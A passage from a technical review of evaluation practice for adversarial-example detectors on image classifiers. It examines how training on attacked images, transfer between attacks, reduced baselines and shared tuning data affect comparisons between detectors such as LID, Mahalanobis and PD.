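| LID | 14.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 11.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.7 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

BIM causes the largest average loss for two of the three detectors, although one might expect it to be the easiest attack to transfer to because it is FGSM repeated in small steps. Only the Mahalanobis detector loses least on BIM. The losses also vary widely between classifiers. LID lost 30 and 41 points against BIM on the two CIFAR-100 classifiers but no more than 6 on any of the other four. The Mahalanobis detector's average loss on DeepFool comes mostly from the ResNets for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and its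 loss on the DenseNets never exceeded 2 points.

These losses affect the comparison between detectors. Over the same 18 combinations of classifier and attack, the Mahalanobis detector leads LID by an average of 5.4 points when both train on the test attack and 13.5 points when both train on FGSM. The choice of training attack therefore accounts for eight points of the larger lead. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, training on FGSM reduced the leading detector's advantage on three of the four attacks, so there is no general rule about which detector a transfer test favours.

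Differences of a point or two are less reliable. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Lee and colleagues report two AUROCs for kernel density with uncertainty on FGSM, 81.21% and 83.51%, although the training and test attacks are the same in both cases.

### The same attack with a different confidence setting

A detector trained on one attack can miss images made by the same attack with different settings. Ma and colleagues trained and tested LID on CW images made with the attack's confidence setting, κ, at 0. These images barely cross the classifier's decision boundary. Other researchers then showed that high-confidence images could get past that detector.

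Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, asked whether training on high-confidence images would solve the problem. They used Ma and colleagues' networks and attacked 1,000 images per dataset. In one experiment they trained a separate detector for each value of κ and tested it at the same value. In another they trained on all five values together. For CW on CIFAR-10 they found:

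| κ | AUROC, trained at this κ | Attacks caught | AUROC, trained on all five | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 84.18% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 83.18% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 82.24% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 82.00% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 82.09% | 41.65% |

Each detector was trained on the same setting it was tested on, so the drop in the second column reflects that high-confidence images were harder for LID to recognise on this network, not a failure to transfer. A low score on an unseen attack may therefore mean either that the detector learned the wrong thing or that the attack is hard to detect even with matching training examples. Distinguishing the two requires a second detector trained on that attack.

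Training on more kinds of attacked images lowered the AUROC at κ = 0 by 15 points and halved the detection rate there, which surprised Lu and colleagues. A logistic regression has only one set of weights, so if different confidence settings need different weights, the compromise may suit none of them. Lu and colleagues don't report false positive rates alongside the detection rates, so the AUROCs are safer to compare.

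A smaller difference between attacks had a large effect too. Lu and colleagues also tested EAD, an extension of CW that penalises the sum of the absolute changes as well as their squares. EAD finds several successful images and keeps the one with the smallest change, measured in one of two ways. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, LID had an AUROC of 93.85% under one measure and 82.22% under the other, even though the detector had trained on matching examples each time. Two papers that both report results "on EAD" could therefore differ by more than 11 points because of an option in the attack code.

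In another test, the attacker made the images on a different network and passed them to the protected one. With the strongest EAD setting on MNIST, LID caught 31% of the images, although it had trained on the same attack and confidence setting on the protected network. About 68% went undetected and received a wrong label. The detection rate for CW at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10 was only 1%, but most of the missed images did no harm because more than 96% of the CW images failed to fool the protected network.

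Ma and colleagues replied in their conference slides that LID works better on networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's values during training. With it, they reported AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 98.75% for CW at κ = 0 and 98.45% at κ = 40. These figures suggest that part of LID's weakness came from the network, but they don't show whether LID transfers between confidence settings, because the slides don't list the attacks used to train these detectors.

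LID can still miss many high-confidence attacks when the network uses batch normalisation. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, trained LID on a high-confidence version of CW. It detected 84.51% of these attacks on MNIST but only 55.03% on CIFAR-10, where their network used batch normalisation. Its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 7.3%.

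### Is training on one attack still supervision?

In a published NeurIPS 2018 review of *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, one reviewer objected to training detectors on the test attack. The reviewer argued that researchers should evaluate a detector without knowing what the attack looks like, because otherwise "it's just a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer accepted that earlier papers had done this but thought it was time to stop.

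The objection is right about deployment. LID's 96.89% on BIM shows that its layer scores contain enough information to recognise that attack on that classifier. But a defender without examples of BIM might not have caught it, and the 55.82% suggests that a defender with only FGSM examples would not.

Lee and colleagues had, however, tested transfer from one simple attack, FGSM. The reviewer gave them credit for a related test, in which they tuned the detector on FGSM images and used it to recognise out-of-distribution images, and asked them to give it more prominence. Their results for FGSM-trained detectors on BIM, DeepFool and CW partly address the same concern for attacks, but they tested transfer only from FGSM. Ma and colleagues did the same, and left the other pairings of training and test attacks to future work.

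Another reviewer of the same paper described the FGSM-only results as "unsupervised", which is wrong under the strict definition. Lee and colleagues used labelled attacked images to set the layer weights, the direction of the score and the strength of the pre-processing. Someone with only clean images would not have this information. Only the test attacks were new, and they have a lot in common with FGSM, since BIM repeats the same step and DeepFool and CW also follow gradients of the same classifier.

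If a new detector trained only on clean images reached an AUROC of 90% on BIM with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it would trail LID trained on BIM by 7 points and lead LID trained on FGSM by 34 points. In both cases, LID would have used attacked images that the new detector never saw. Calling the second comparison "unsupervised" would hide LID's use of attacked images and the fact that they came from a different attack from the one in the test.

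### Transfer tests in recent papers

Recent papers often train detectors on PGD instead of FGSM. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for networks such as CLIP, which measure how well an image matches text. The detector compares each image with a fixed set of general descriptions, summarises the matches in 43 numbers and passes these to a small neural network trained on clean and attacked images.

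They compare detectors trained on each attack separately with detectors trained only on PGD. Training only on PGD lowers AUROC by an average of 3.7 points across three datasets, three networks and four unseen attacks. The largest average drop, 6.8 points, is on an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding noise. The smallest, 1.6 points, is on AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks that in its standard form includes versions of PGD. In this experiment, unlike Lee and colleagues', detectors transfer best to attacks similar to the one they were trained on.

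A small drop in AUROC can matter when the AUROC starts near 100%. On CIFAR-10 with one of the networks, the AUROC for CW falls from 99.59% to 90.35%. The share of pairs in which the detector rates the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one therefore rises from 0.41% to 9.65%, more than twentyfold.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a much simpler score, the highest class probability, which needs no training on attacked images. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same network, it beat the PGD-trained detector on all four unseen attacks. On STL-10, another set of photographs, it reached only 62.62% on CW, while the PGD-trained detector reached 93.40%. Training on a different attack can therefore give an advantage of about 30 points over this simpler score on one dataset and no advantage on another.

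A transfer figure is hard to interpret without the matched result, which is the detection rate when a detector is trained and tested on the same attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* tests detectors trained on FGSM and PGD against attacks they had not seen. The Mahalanobis baseline caught 51% of CW attacks but between 80% and 90% of three other kinds. The transfer table lists only unseen attacks, so readers can't tell whether the baseline lacked suitable training examples for CW or whether CW is hard for it even with them.

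*NeuroTrace* uses the term "attack-agnostic" more carefully than most papers. Its detector represents the activity an input produces throughout the network as a graph, then classifies the graph with a second neural network. One version was trained on a mixture of all the attacks in the test and reached at least 99.75% accuracy on each. The paper does not apply the term to this result because none of the attacks was new to the detector.

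In a stricter test, the researchers trained the detector on attacks that need only the classifier's outputs and tested it on attacks that use its gradients, then did the reverse. The AUROC was at least 99.78%, and accuracy was between 96.67% and 100%. These results are excellent, but they probably come from a very small sample. A test with 30 clean and 30 attacked inputs has 900 clean-attacked pairs, and ranking one of them wrongly gives an AUROC of 99.89%. The other figures also fit a test of that size.

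In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried every pairing of four sets of attacked images: FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of altered ImageNet photographs. Their detector computes 51 measurements directly from the pixels, such as the strength of fine detail and the direction of edges, and gives them to a small classifier.

When the attack changes, a detector's scores can still separate clean from attacked images almost perfectly while its threshold is in the wrong place, so it misclassifies many of them. Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on DAmageNet, and it had an accuracy of 99.62% and an AUROC of 99.86% on other images from that set. When they trained it on CW instead, its AUROC on DAmageNet was still 99.19%, but its accuracy fell to 86.17%.

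Suppose clean images score between 0.1 and 0.2, images from the training attack score above 0.8, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. If a new attack produces scores between 0.3 and 0.4, the AUROC is still 100%, but the detector catches none of the attacked images. A threshold set on clean images, just above 0.2, would catch them all. In this case, training on attacked examples has produced a useful score but a poor threshold, and AUROC alone would not reveal the problem.

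## What is left of a supervised detector when its supervision is removed?

LID and the Mahalanobis detector each compute one score per layer from clean data, and a logistic regression trained on attacked images then combines the scores. Researchers who want a version that uses only clean data usually keep the layer scores and drop the regression. They then need another way to combine as many as 26 scores, and the result can depend heavily on the method they choose.

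The regression ranks images by a weighted sum of their layer scores, w₁t₁ + … + w_L t_L, as Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) show in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*.

Once the researcher has fixed the layers and settings, attacked images affect the AUROC only through the weights, including their signs.

### Adding up the layers

The simplest replacement gives every layer the same weight. Suppose layer A responds to an attack and layer B does not, and B's scores happen to be about ten times as large:

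| Image | A | B | A + B | A + B/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 4 |
| Clean 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Clean 3 | 3 | 40 | 43 | 7 |
| Clean 4 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| Attacked 1 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Attacked 2 | 6 | 15 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Attacked 3 | 5 | 35 | 40 | 8.5 |
| Attacked 4 | 6 | 35 | 41 | 9.5 |

Layer A alone has an AUROC of 100%, and a regression could match this by giving layer B a weight of zero. Layer B alone has an AUROC of 50%, and so does the unweighted sum of the two layers, because B's variation is much larger than the difference in A between clean and adversarial inputs.

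Dividing B by ten gives both layers the same range on clean images, and choosing that factor requires no attacked images. Only one of the 16 pairs is now in the wrong order, so the AUROC rises to 94%. With two layers, rescaling recovers most of the lost performance.

An unweighted sum of the layer scores helps less when many of the layers are useless. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and independent between layers, and an attack raises one layer's score by two standard deviations without affecting the others. That layer alone has an AUROC of 92%. Adding one useless layer with the same spread lowers the AUROC to 84%, and adding 25 lowers it to 61%. In real networks the layers are correlated and an attack usually affects several of them, so the loss could be much smaller.

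Taking the highest rescaled score instead of the sum works perfectly in the table. But with many layers, clean images will often have an extreme score in at least one layer by chance. If there are 26 independent layers and each layer's score exceeds its own limit on 1% of clean images, 23% of clean images will exceed at least one limit.

### Using p-values or a single layer

Raghuram and colleagues put the layers' scores on a common scale by converting each one to a p-value, the share of clean images whose score at that layer is at least as extreme. They then combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms.

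Fisher's method gives more weight to one very unusual layer than a plain average does. Suppose one image has p-values of 0.01 and 0.50 at two layers, while another has 0.10 at both. The second image has the lower average p-value, so averaging ranks it as more suspicious. Fisher's method ranks the first as more suspicious, because it scores the first −ln 0.01 − ln 0.50 = 5.3 and the second 4.6.

Layers that don't help detection still add noise. With 26 independent layers, the negative log p-values of a clean image sum to about 26, give or take 5. An image with a p-value of 0.001 at one layer and ordinary values elsewhere gets about 32, which many clean images will also reach. Using p-values also doesn't determine whether high or low scores are suspicious. Raghuram and colleagues avoid this problem by using a score that is always higher for more unusual images.

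Another option is to use only one layer, which removes the need for layer weights. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* computes a Mahalanobis score from one chosen layer, but still uses attacked examples to set the threshold, by training a binary classifier on the scores of clean and attacked examples.

Raghuram and colleagues measured what their own detector loses when it uses only the network's final layer. They report average precision, which summarises what share of the flagged images were really attacked as the threshold varies:

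| Test | All layers | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), PGD | 73.8% | 63.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN), CW | 96.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The loss from removing supervision ranges from nothing to ten points. Choosing between Fisher's method and two other ways of combining the layers mattered less, changing average precision by at most three points in these tests. These figures come from a score based on the classes of an image's neighbours, so the loss for LID might be larger or smaller.

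### Drawing a boundary around clean images

A one-class SVM takes all the layer scores at once. It usually measures how similar two images are with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

K(x, x') = exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x')‖² / (2σ²)),

where Φ(x) is the list of scores for image x and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. This avoids having to choose a direction, because the SVM can flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

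It does not solve the problem of weights, though. The squared distance sums the squared differences across layers, so layers with large variation dominate. In the two-layer table, the squared distance from the first attacked image to the fourth clean one is 1² + 5² = 26, while the squared distance between the two closest clean images is 104. The attacked image therefore looks quite normal, even though layer A separates it from every clean image. Rescaling helps here too, but the SVM can't learn from clean images alone which layers an attack will affect.

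### The persistence-diagram detector

PD, the detector that Goibert and colleagues compared with LID and Mahalanobis, is based on the idea that training makes some of a network's connections much stronger and leaves many others almost unchanged. They expected most of the signal from a clean image to pass through the strengthened connections, and more of the signal from an attacked image to pass through the almost unchanged ones.

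For each image, PD computes the strength of every connection as |activation × weight|, where the activation is the output of the neuron where the connection starts. It keeps only the connections whose weights grew least in absolute value during training. For the SVHN network, these are the lowest 27.5% of connections in the last convolutional and linear layers. PD keeps the same connections for every image, but their strengths vary.

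PD then summarises the pattern of connection strengths as a persistence diagram. It adds the connections one at a time, strongest first, and records when each group of connected neurons appears and when it merges with an older group. Suppose four neurons are joined in a chain, A–B–C–D. If the strengths along the chain are 2, 3 and 4, the group C–D appears at strength 4 and the other neurons join it one by one, so the diagram has one point. If the strengths are 5, 1 and 4, A–B appears at 5 and C–D at 4, and they merge at 1, so the diagram has two points. Goibert and colleagues expected attacked images to produce more points.

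PD compares two diagrams using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which estimates how far the points in one would have to move to match the points in the other. PD approximates this distance along 50 directions and uses it in place of the squared distance in the kernel above. The SVM then learns a boundary around the clean diagrams.

They tested the detectors on PGD, CW and Boundary attacks, using two small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and two ResNets for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They kept only successful attacks and used different images for the clean set. PD had the highest AUROC everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where the results were similar.

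They also tried feeding the strengths of the same connections directly to an SVM with an RBF kernel. This was competitive with LID and Mahalanobis on the two small networks but worked well only on simple networks or attacks. PD differs from this simpler version in both its use of diagrams and its kernel, so either or both could explain its advantage.

### How much of the lead comes from the reduction

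The SVHN test with and without attacked training examples used a ResNet and PGD with ε = 0.01. The table sets its AUROCs, in percent, beside their 80% confidence intervals:

| Detector | With attacked examples | Clean examples only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 88.4 (85.8–91.0) | 87.3 (85.1–90.2) | 1.1 |
| LID | 83.5 (79.9–87.0) | 77.6 (74.4–81.7) | 5.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.2 (73.7–81.1) | 71.2 (66.4–74.8) | 6.0 |

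The order is the same in both columns. PD's lead in points depends on who gets to use the attacked examples:

| Detectors trained on attacked examples | Lead over LID | Lead over Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 16.1 |
| All | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Only the older detector | 3.8 | 10.1 |

The last row compares PD trained only on clean data with baselines trained on the test attack. PD still leads, but its lead over LID is only 39% of what it was when every detector trained on clean data. The other 5.9 points of that earlier lead came from removing LID's supervision. Mahalanobis loses almost the same number of points without supervision, but PD's lead over it is much larger, so removing supervision accounts for only 37% of that lead.

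The intervals for PD and LID are 3.4 points apart when both train on clean data, but they overlap whenever LID uses attacked examples, even if PD doesn't. Overlap doesn't show that the detectors are equally good, and a confidence interval for the difference between them would be more informative.

These intervals are also wider than their label suggests. Goibert and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples half the size of the full test set. Smaller samples vary more, so the intervals should be about 40% wider than 80% intervals based on full-size samples. But every sample was scored with the same trained detector, so the intervals leave out any variation from retraining it.

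PD's small loss may mean that its features work well without supervision. Supervision may also have helped PD less to begin with, because PD merges all the selected layers into one diagram before passing anything to the SVM. LID and Mahalanobis give the SVM separate scores for each layer, so it can learn from attacked examples which layers matter.

### What the shared SVM did not equalise

Training every detector on clean images made the comparison more equal, but several differences remained. PD used a kernel designed for its diagrams, which it needed because a diagram is not a fixed list of numbers. LID and Mahalanobis used the RBF kernel, and nobody searched for a kernel that suits LID equally well. The published LID detector uses logistic regression, but even the "supervised" LID in the table is an SVM trained on LID scores.

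Unlike LID, PD also needs the network's weights from before training, which people who download a trained network often don't have. Goibert and colleagues lacked them for CIFAR-100 because they used a pretrained network, so they had to select connections by the size of the trained weights instead.

The choice of settings may have brought some supervision back. Goibert and colleagues cross-validated the settings of all three detectors and kept the best ones. PD's settings were the layers and the share of connections to keep. They don't say how they judged the settings, but they plot PD's AUROC on PGD attacks against the share of connections kept. If they chose settings by AUROC, all three detectors used attacked examples before the clean-only training began.

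On CIFAR-100, with settings tuned to each attack, PD clearly beat LID on PGD, but neither did much better than chance on CW or Boundary.

They also made changes that have little to do with supervision, such as using weaker PGD attacks than Lee and colleagues did.

### Is a reduced LID still LID?

Training every detector only on clean images makes their features easier to compare. If only one of two detectors was trained on the test attack, the difference in their results reflects both the quality of their features and the advantage of that training.

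Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, replace the regressions in LID and Mahalanobis with one-class SVMs for a similar reason. They want to find out whether the detectors' performance comes from the methods themselves or from the attacked training data. They keep the original layer scores and add "-OC", for one-class, to the detectors' names. Goibert and colleagues explain the one-class SVM in their appendix but still call the baselines LID and Mahalanobis.

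The label matters because a reduced detector's low score may mean that its features contain little information about attacks or that the replacement rule uses them badly. In the SVHN test, LID's features gave an AUROC of at least 83.5% with an SVM whose training included attacked examples. The 77.6% without attacked examples is the result for LID's features with one particular one-class SVM, and a different rule fitted only to clean examples might do better or worse.

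Drenkow and colleagues' experiments also show how a reduction can take away more than attacked examples. Their own detector projects an image's features into eight random 16-dimensional spaces, finds the nearest class average in each and flags the image if the answers disagree too often. In the main tests, they gave every detector only about 400 clean images. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with ten times as many. For PGD on a ResNet18, the AUROCs were:

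| Detector | About 400 clean images | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| New detector | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Mahalanobis-OC | 55.0% | 86.4% |
| LID-OC | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The new detector's lead over the reduced Mahalanobis falls from 41.4 points to 10.2. Most of the original lead therefore came from the small number of clean images rather than the lack of attacked ones. Lee and colleagues had computed the class averages and covariance matrix from the classifier's training images (50,000 for CIFAR-10). With only 400 images, the covariance matrix for a layer of 512 features, such as the last one before this network's classifier, can't be inverted without some correction.

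Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that most of the difference in their main results comes from the small clean set, and a detector that works with 400 images is useful. But their results with more clean images show that the Mahalanobis score can also be useful without attacked examples, and someone who saw only the main table could easily conclude otherwise.

Some of the results for reduced detectors may not measure detection. On a DenseNet, Mahalanobis-OC had an AUROC of exactly 50.0% for all six kinds of altered image on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Twelve identical results at chance level suggest that the detector gave every image the same score, perhaps because of a numerical failure. A researcher who sees this in a baseline should check the baseline's code before comparing other detectors with it.

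One way to avoid building a reduced version of a supervised detector is to let it keep its supervision. Raghuram and colleagues trained LID and Mahalanobis on attacked images and compared them with their own clean-only detector, which came out ahead in almost all their attack tests. This win is harder to dismiss because the baselines had more information. Mahalanobis performed better than their detector at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets, where it had examples of unfamiliar images to train on.

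*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* trains LID and Mahalanobis on adversarial examples, but only on those made with FGSM. Its own detector uses only statistics from clean images and has an accuracy of more than 80% on the various attacks tested. Its overall accuracy is slightly lower than that of the other detectors, but it might well have ranked first if the baselines had been run without their supervision.

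Giving every detector the same information isolates the quality of the features more directly than either approach. A reduced baseline is useful for that purpose, provided its name describes it accurately, such as "LID scores with a one-class SVM, clean data only". Beating it shows an advantage over that combination, but claiming an improvement on LID as published also requires a result for LID with its regression.

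### Baselines designed for clean data

Another solution is to choose baselines that never had a regression trained on attacked images. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) did this in *Pulling Back the Curtain* when they tested their detector, U-CAN. They describe the Mahalanobis detector as supervised and leave it out of the experiments. Their three baselines are Feature Squeezing, Deep k-NN and Deep Neural Rejection. Deep k-NN compares an image with its nearest clean neighbours at each layer, and Deep Neural Rejection combines SVM classifiers attached to several layers. Feature Squeezing needs no attacked images for training, although its designers used some to choose their squeezers.

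U-CAN attaches a small network to each of several layers of the classifier, which stays unchanged. These networks learn from clean images to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. Mizrahi and colleagues then measure how well each layer separates the classes on clean validation images and use the layers from a chosen depth onwards. They can therefore select layers without attacked images, although a layer that separates classes well isn't necessarily the best at revealing attacks.

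U-CAN doesn't make the final decision itself. It passes its improved features to an existing detector, such as Deep k-NN. The comparison between Deep k-NN with and without U-CAN is therefore especially useful, because the detection rule is the same and neither version trains on attacks. With a budget of 16/255, adding U-CAN raises the average F1 score by about five points on each of four attacks. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that were attacked, with recall, the share of attacked images that were flagged:

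F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average gain for Deep Neural Rejection is larger, between 7 and 17 points, but some individual results get worse. Under the CW attack on ImageNet images, U-CAN raises its F1 from 66.4% to 96.2% on a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, but lowers it from 99.1% to 90.4% on VGG-16, an older type. U-CAN helped most where the original detector had failed, and it sometimes weakened a detector that already worked well.

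These results still depended on attacked images. For every combination of detector, attack, classifier and dataset, Mizrahi and colleagues reported the threshold with the highest F1, which they could find only by using the attacked test images. None of the detectors had special access, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose these thresholds. Under the strict definition, the reported scores are supervised.

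The search for thresholds also seems to have missed some obvious ones, such as a threshold that flags every image. If half the test images are attacked, flagging them all gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7%. Many of Deep Neural Rejection's scores are almost exactly this, but Feature Squeezing scores only 11.2% and 2.7% in two of the nine CW tests at 16/255.

Feature Squeezing's mean F1 for CW is 64.8%, 21 points below the 85.8% for U-CAN with Deep k-NN. Replacing Feature Squeezing's two low scores with 66.7% raises its mean to 78.1% and cuts the gap to 7.7 points. Most of U-CAN's average lead on this attack therefore comes from how the threshold search handled two failures. Feature Squeezing would still be a poor detector in those two tests, since flagging everything is no use in practice.

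## Can all detectors be given the same supervision instead?

One way to give two detectors the same supervision is to remove LID's attacked examples. Another is to give attacked examples to every detector, including those designed to work without them. The researcher then has to choose which attacks generate the examples, and this choice can change which detector performs best.

### Training every detector on the same attacked examples

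The simplest design is to train all detectors on the same clean and attacked images and test them on the same attack. This measures how well each detector recognises an attack the defender already knows. It favours detectors that produce many numbers for each image, because training on the attacked examples can identify which numbers are reliable. A detector with a single score gains much less, since the attacked examples can only be used to decide whether high or low scores indicate an attack and where to set the threshold.

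Equal supervision also requires building a supervised version of any detector designed for clean data, and some comparisons leave this out. *NeuroTrace* compares its detector, which trains on attacked inputs, with CIGA, which uses one-class classifiers. On PGD, it reports detection rates of 99.75% for its own detector and 90.09% for CIGA. The 99.75% matches the accuracy of the NeuroTrace version trained on all six attacks in the test. Without a supervised CIGA or a one-class NeuroTrace, readers can't tell how much of the 9.7-point lead comes from the training data.

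Research on detecting foreign images, usually called out-of-distribution detection, has had the same dispute. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis detector with ODIN, an older detector that uses the classifier's highest class probability. ODIN first softens the probabilities with a temperature, as MagNet does, and changes the pixels slightly to raise the highest probability. They tuned both detectors in the same two ways, on images from the foreign dataset used in the test or on FGSM attacks.

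On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where FGSM tuning cut the Mahalanobis detector's rejection of house numbers from 91.9% to 41.9%, ODIN's fell from 62.7% to 12.2%. That is worse than the 20.3% that the highest class probability reaches with no tuning at all. Both detectors lost about 50 points, so the gap between them barely changed. Mixing the two kinds of tuning changes it completely. The last column averages the gap over all 18 combinations of classifier and foreign dataset:

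| Mahalanobis tuned on | ODIN tuned on | Mahalanobis lead, this test | Average lead, 18 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign images | Foreign images | 29.2 | 22.7 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Foreign images | FGSM | 79.7 | 33.8 |
| FGSM | Foreign images | −20.8 | 14.2 |

Lee and colleagues made one of the unequal comparisons themselves, writing that their Mahalanobis detector tuned on FGSM outperforms even ODIN tuned on foreign images. This holds in 15 of the 18 tests, and it is a strong result because their detector had the worse tuning data. In all three exceptions, the foreign images were house numbers.

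Giving detectors the same supervision removes one unfair advantage, but the result still applies only to the examples they shared. For instance, the Mahalanobis detector's average lead over LID more than doubled when both trained on FGSM instead of the attack used for testing.

### Leaving one attack out

A defender often has examples of older attacks but not of the next one. To imitate this, a researcher can train on all attacks but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each attack has had its turn. With FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW, the design could work as follows:

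1. Take clean images that the classifier labels correctly, and put 1,200 in a training set and 1,000 in a test set. Attack every image with all four methods. No copy of a test image may enter the training set.
2. To leave out CW, train on the 1,200 clean training images and 1,200 attacked ones, 400 each from FGSM, BIM and DeepFool.
3. Choose settings such as LID's k without looking at CW. For each candidate value, train on two of the three available attacks and check the result on the third, using training images set aside for this. Do this for all three pairs and keep the value with the best average.
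4. Retrain on all three attacks with that value, and test on the clean test images and their CW copies.
5. Train a second detector on 1,200 CW copies and test it on the same images.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other three attacks.

With five candidate values of k, leaving out each attack requires 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 training runs, or 64 in total, not counting those for the detectors in step 5, which show how hard each attack is to detect. Keeping the number of attacked images at 1,200 matters because one detector might otherwise do better simply from having more examples.

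Suppose two detectors, A and B, produce these AUROCs:

| Test attack | A, trained on it | A, trained on the other three | B, trained on it | B, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| BIM | 98 | 90 | 94 | 92 |
| DeepFool | 90 | 72 | 86 | 84 |
| CW | 93 | 77 | 85 | 82 |
| Average | 95 | 84 | 90 | 88 |

Detector A scores five points higher than B against known attacks but four points lower against new ones. The design favours detectors like B, whose features respond similarly to different attacks. A detector fitted only to clean images can go in the same table, with identical scores in both columns.

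Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, ran this kind of test with foreign datasets in place of attacks. They split each dataset in half, fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. Then they fitted it on the remaining datasets instead and tested it on the same images as before. The AUROCs were:

| What the fit adjusts | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, dataset left out | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, dataset left out |
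|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.84 | 80.84 | 89.13 | 89.13 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 85.23 | 80.42 | 92.09 | 90.15 |
| Weights for all features of one layer | 94.51 | 74.70 | 98.91 | 91.65 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting weights to all the features seems to raise the score by almost 14 points, but the same kind of fit lowers it by six on a dataset the detector has not seen. Lee and Kang conclude that the detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets rather than unfamiliar images in general. The usual check, testing on fresh images from the same dataset, can't reveal this.

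When Lee and Kang fitted networks with up to 540,000 parameters to the same 13 scores, the AUROC on left-out datasets changed by only 0.34 points. The loss in performance depended more on whether the detector's inputs revealed which class an image resembled than on the number of parameters. Attacks may behave differently from datasets, but this suggests that detectors trained directly on a layer's features could lose more performance in a leave-one-attack-out test than those trained on a few summary scores.

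Leaving out an attack proves little if a near-copy of it stays in the training set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tested attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It found that two recent attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, affected almost exactly the same internal features in an early layer. A researcher could leave out such attacks together. But the way an attack is made is a poor guide to which attacks are near-copies of it. Detectors trained on FGSM did much worse on BIM, even though BIM is an iterated version of FGSM.

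### Agreeing in advance on the tuning data

An easier option is to name one set of tuning examples that everyone may use. Researchers working on foreign images moved towards this after 2018. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed a test that uses one dataset of normal images, a second of foreign images for fitting the detector, and a third of different foreign images for testing it. They argued that the foreign images a detector receives in use may not resemble those used to fit it. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) instead changed ODIN so that it no longer had to learn from foreign images.

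Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, put more than 30 methods into one codebase because the lack of a common benchmark had led to unfair comparisons. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) requires that foreign images used for training or tuning share no class with those in the test. Recent papers still follow this practice. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses separate foreign classes for tuning and sets aside 1,000 normal images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet. It notes that some earlier studies had tuned directly on test images.

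The rule seems to work when there is little to tune. Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on the dataset OpenOOD sets aside for tuning, and the result was no better than when they tuned it without the test dataset. This is reassuring for a detector with one setting, but it doesn't cover a regression that learns 26 weights.

A shared tuning set doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different OpenOOD datasets and found that their ranking could change. They also tried FGSM images and random noise as stand-ins for foreign images, but neither was consistently the better choice. Their method withholds some of the classifier's training classes, trains copies of the classifier on the rest, and treats the withheld classes as foreign. This produces foreign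 images from clean data, but it can't produce attacked images.

The OpenOOD benchmark doesn't include attacks. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) added four attacks and tested 16 of the benchmark's detectors. They judged all 16 inadequate, although two based on the Mahalanobis distance partly worked. On ImageNet with a ResNet, 12 of the 16 had an AUROC below 6% on PGD. Reversing their scores would raise the AUROC above 94% on PGD, but would put the same 12 detectors below chance on DeepFool, where their AUROCs were between 55% and 66%.

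A benchmark for attacks would therefore need its own tuning examples. If those came from PGD, these 12 detectors would learn to flag low scores and would fail on DeepFool, while tuning on DeepFool would make them flag high scores and fail on PGD.

### Using the supervised version as a ceiling

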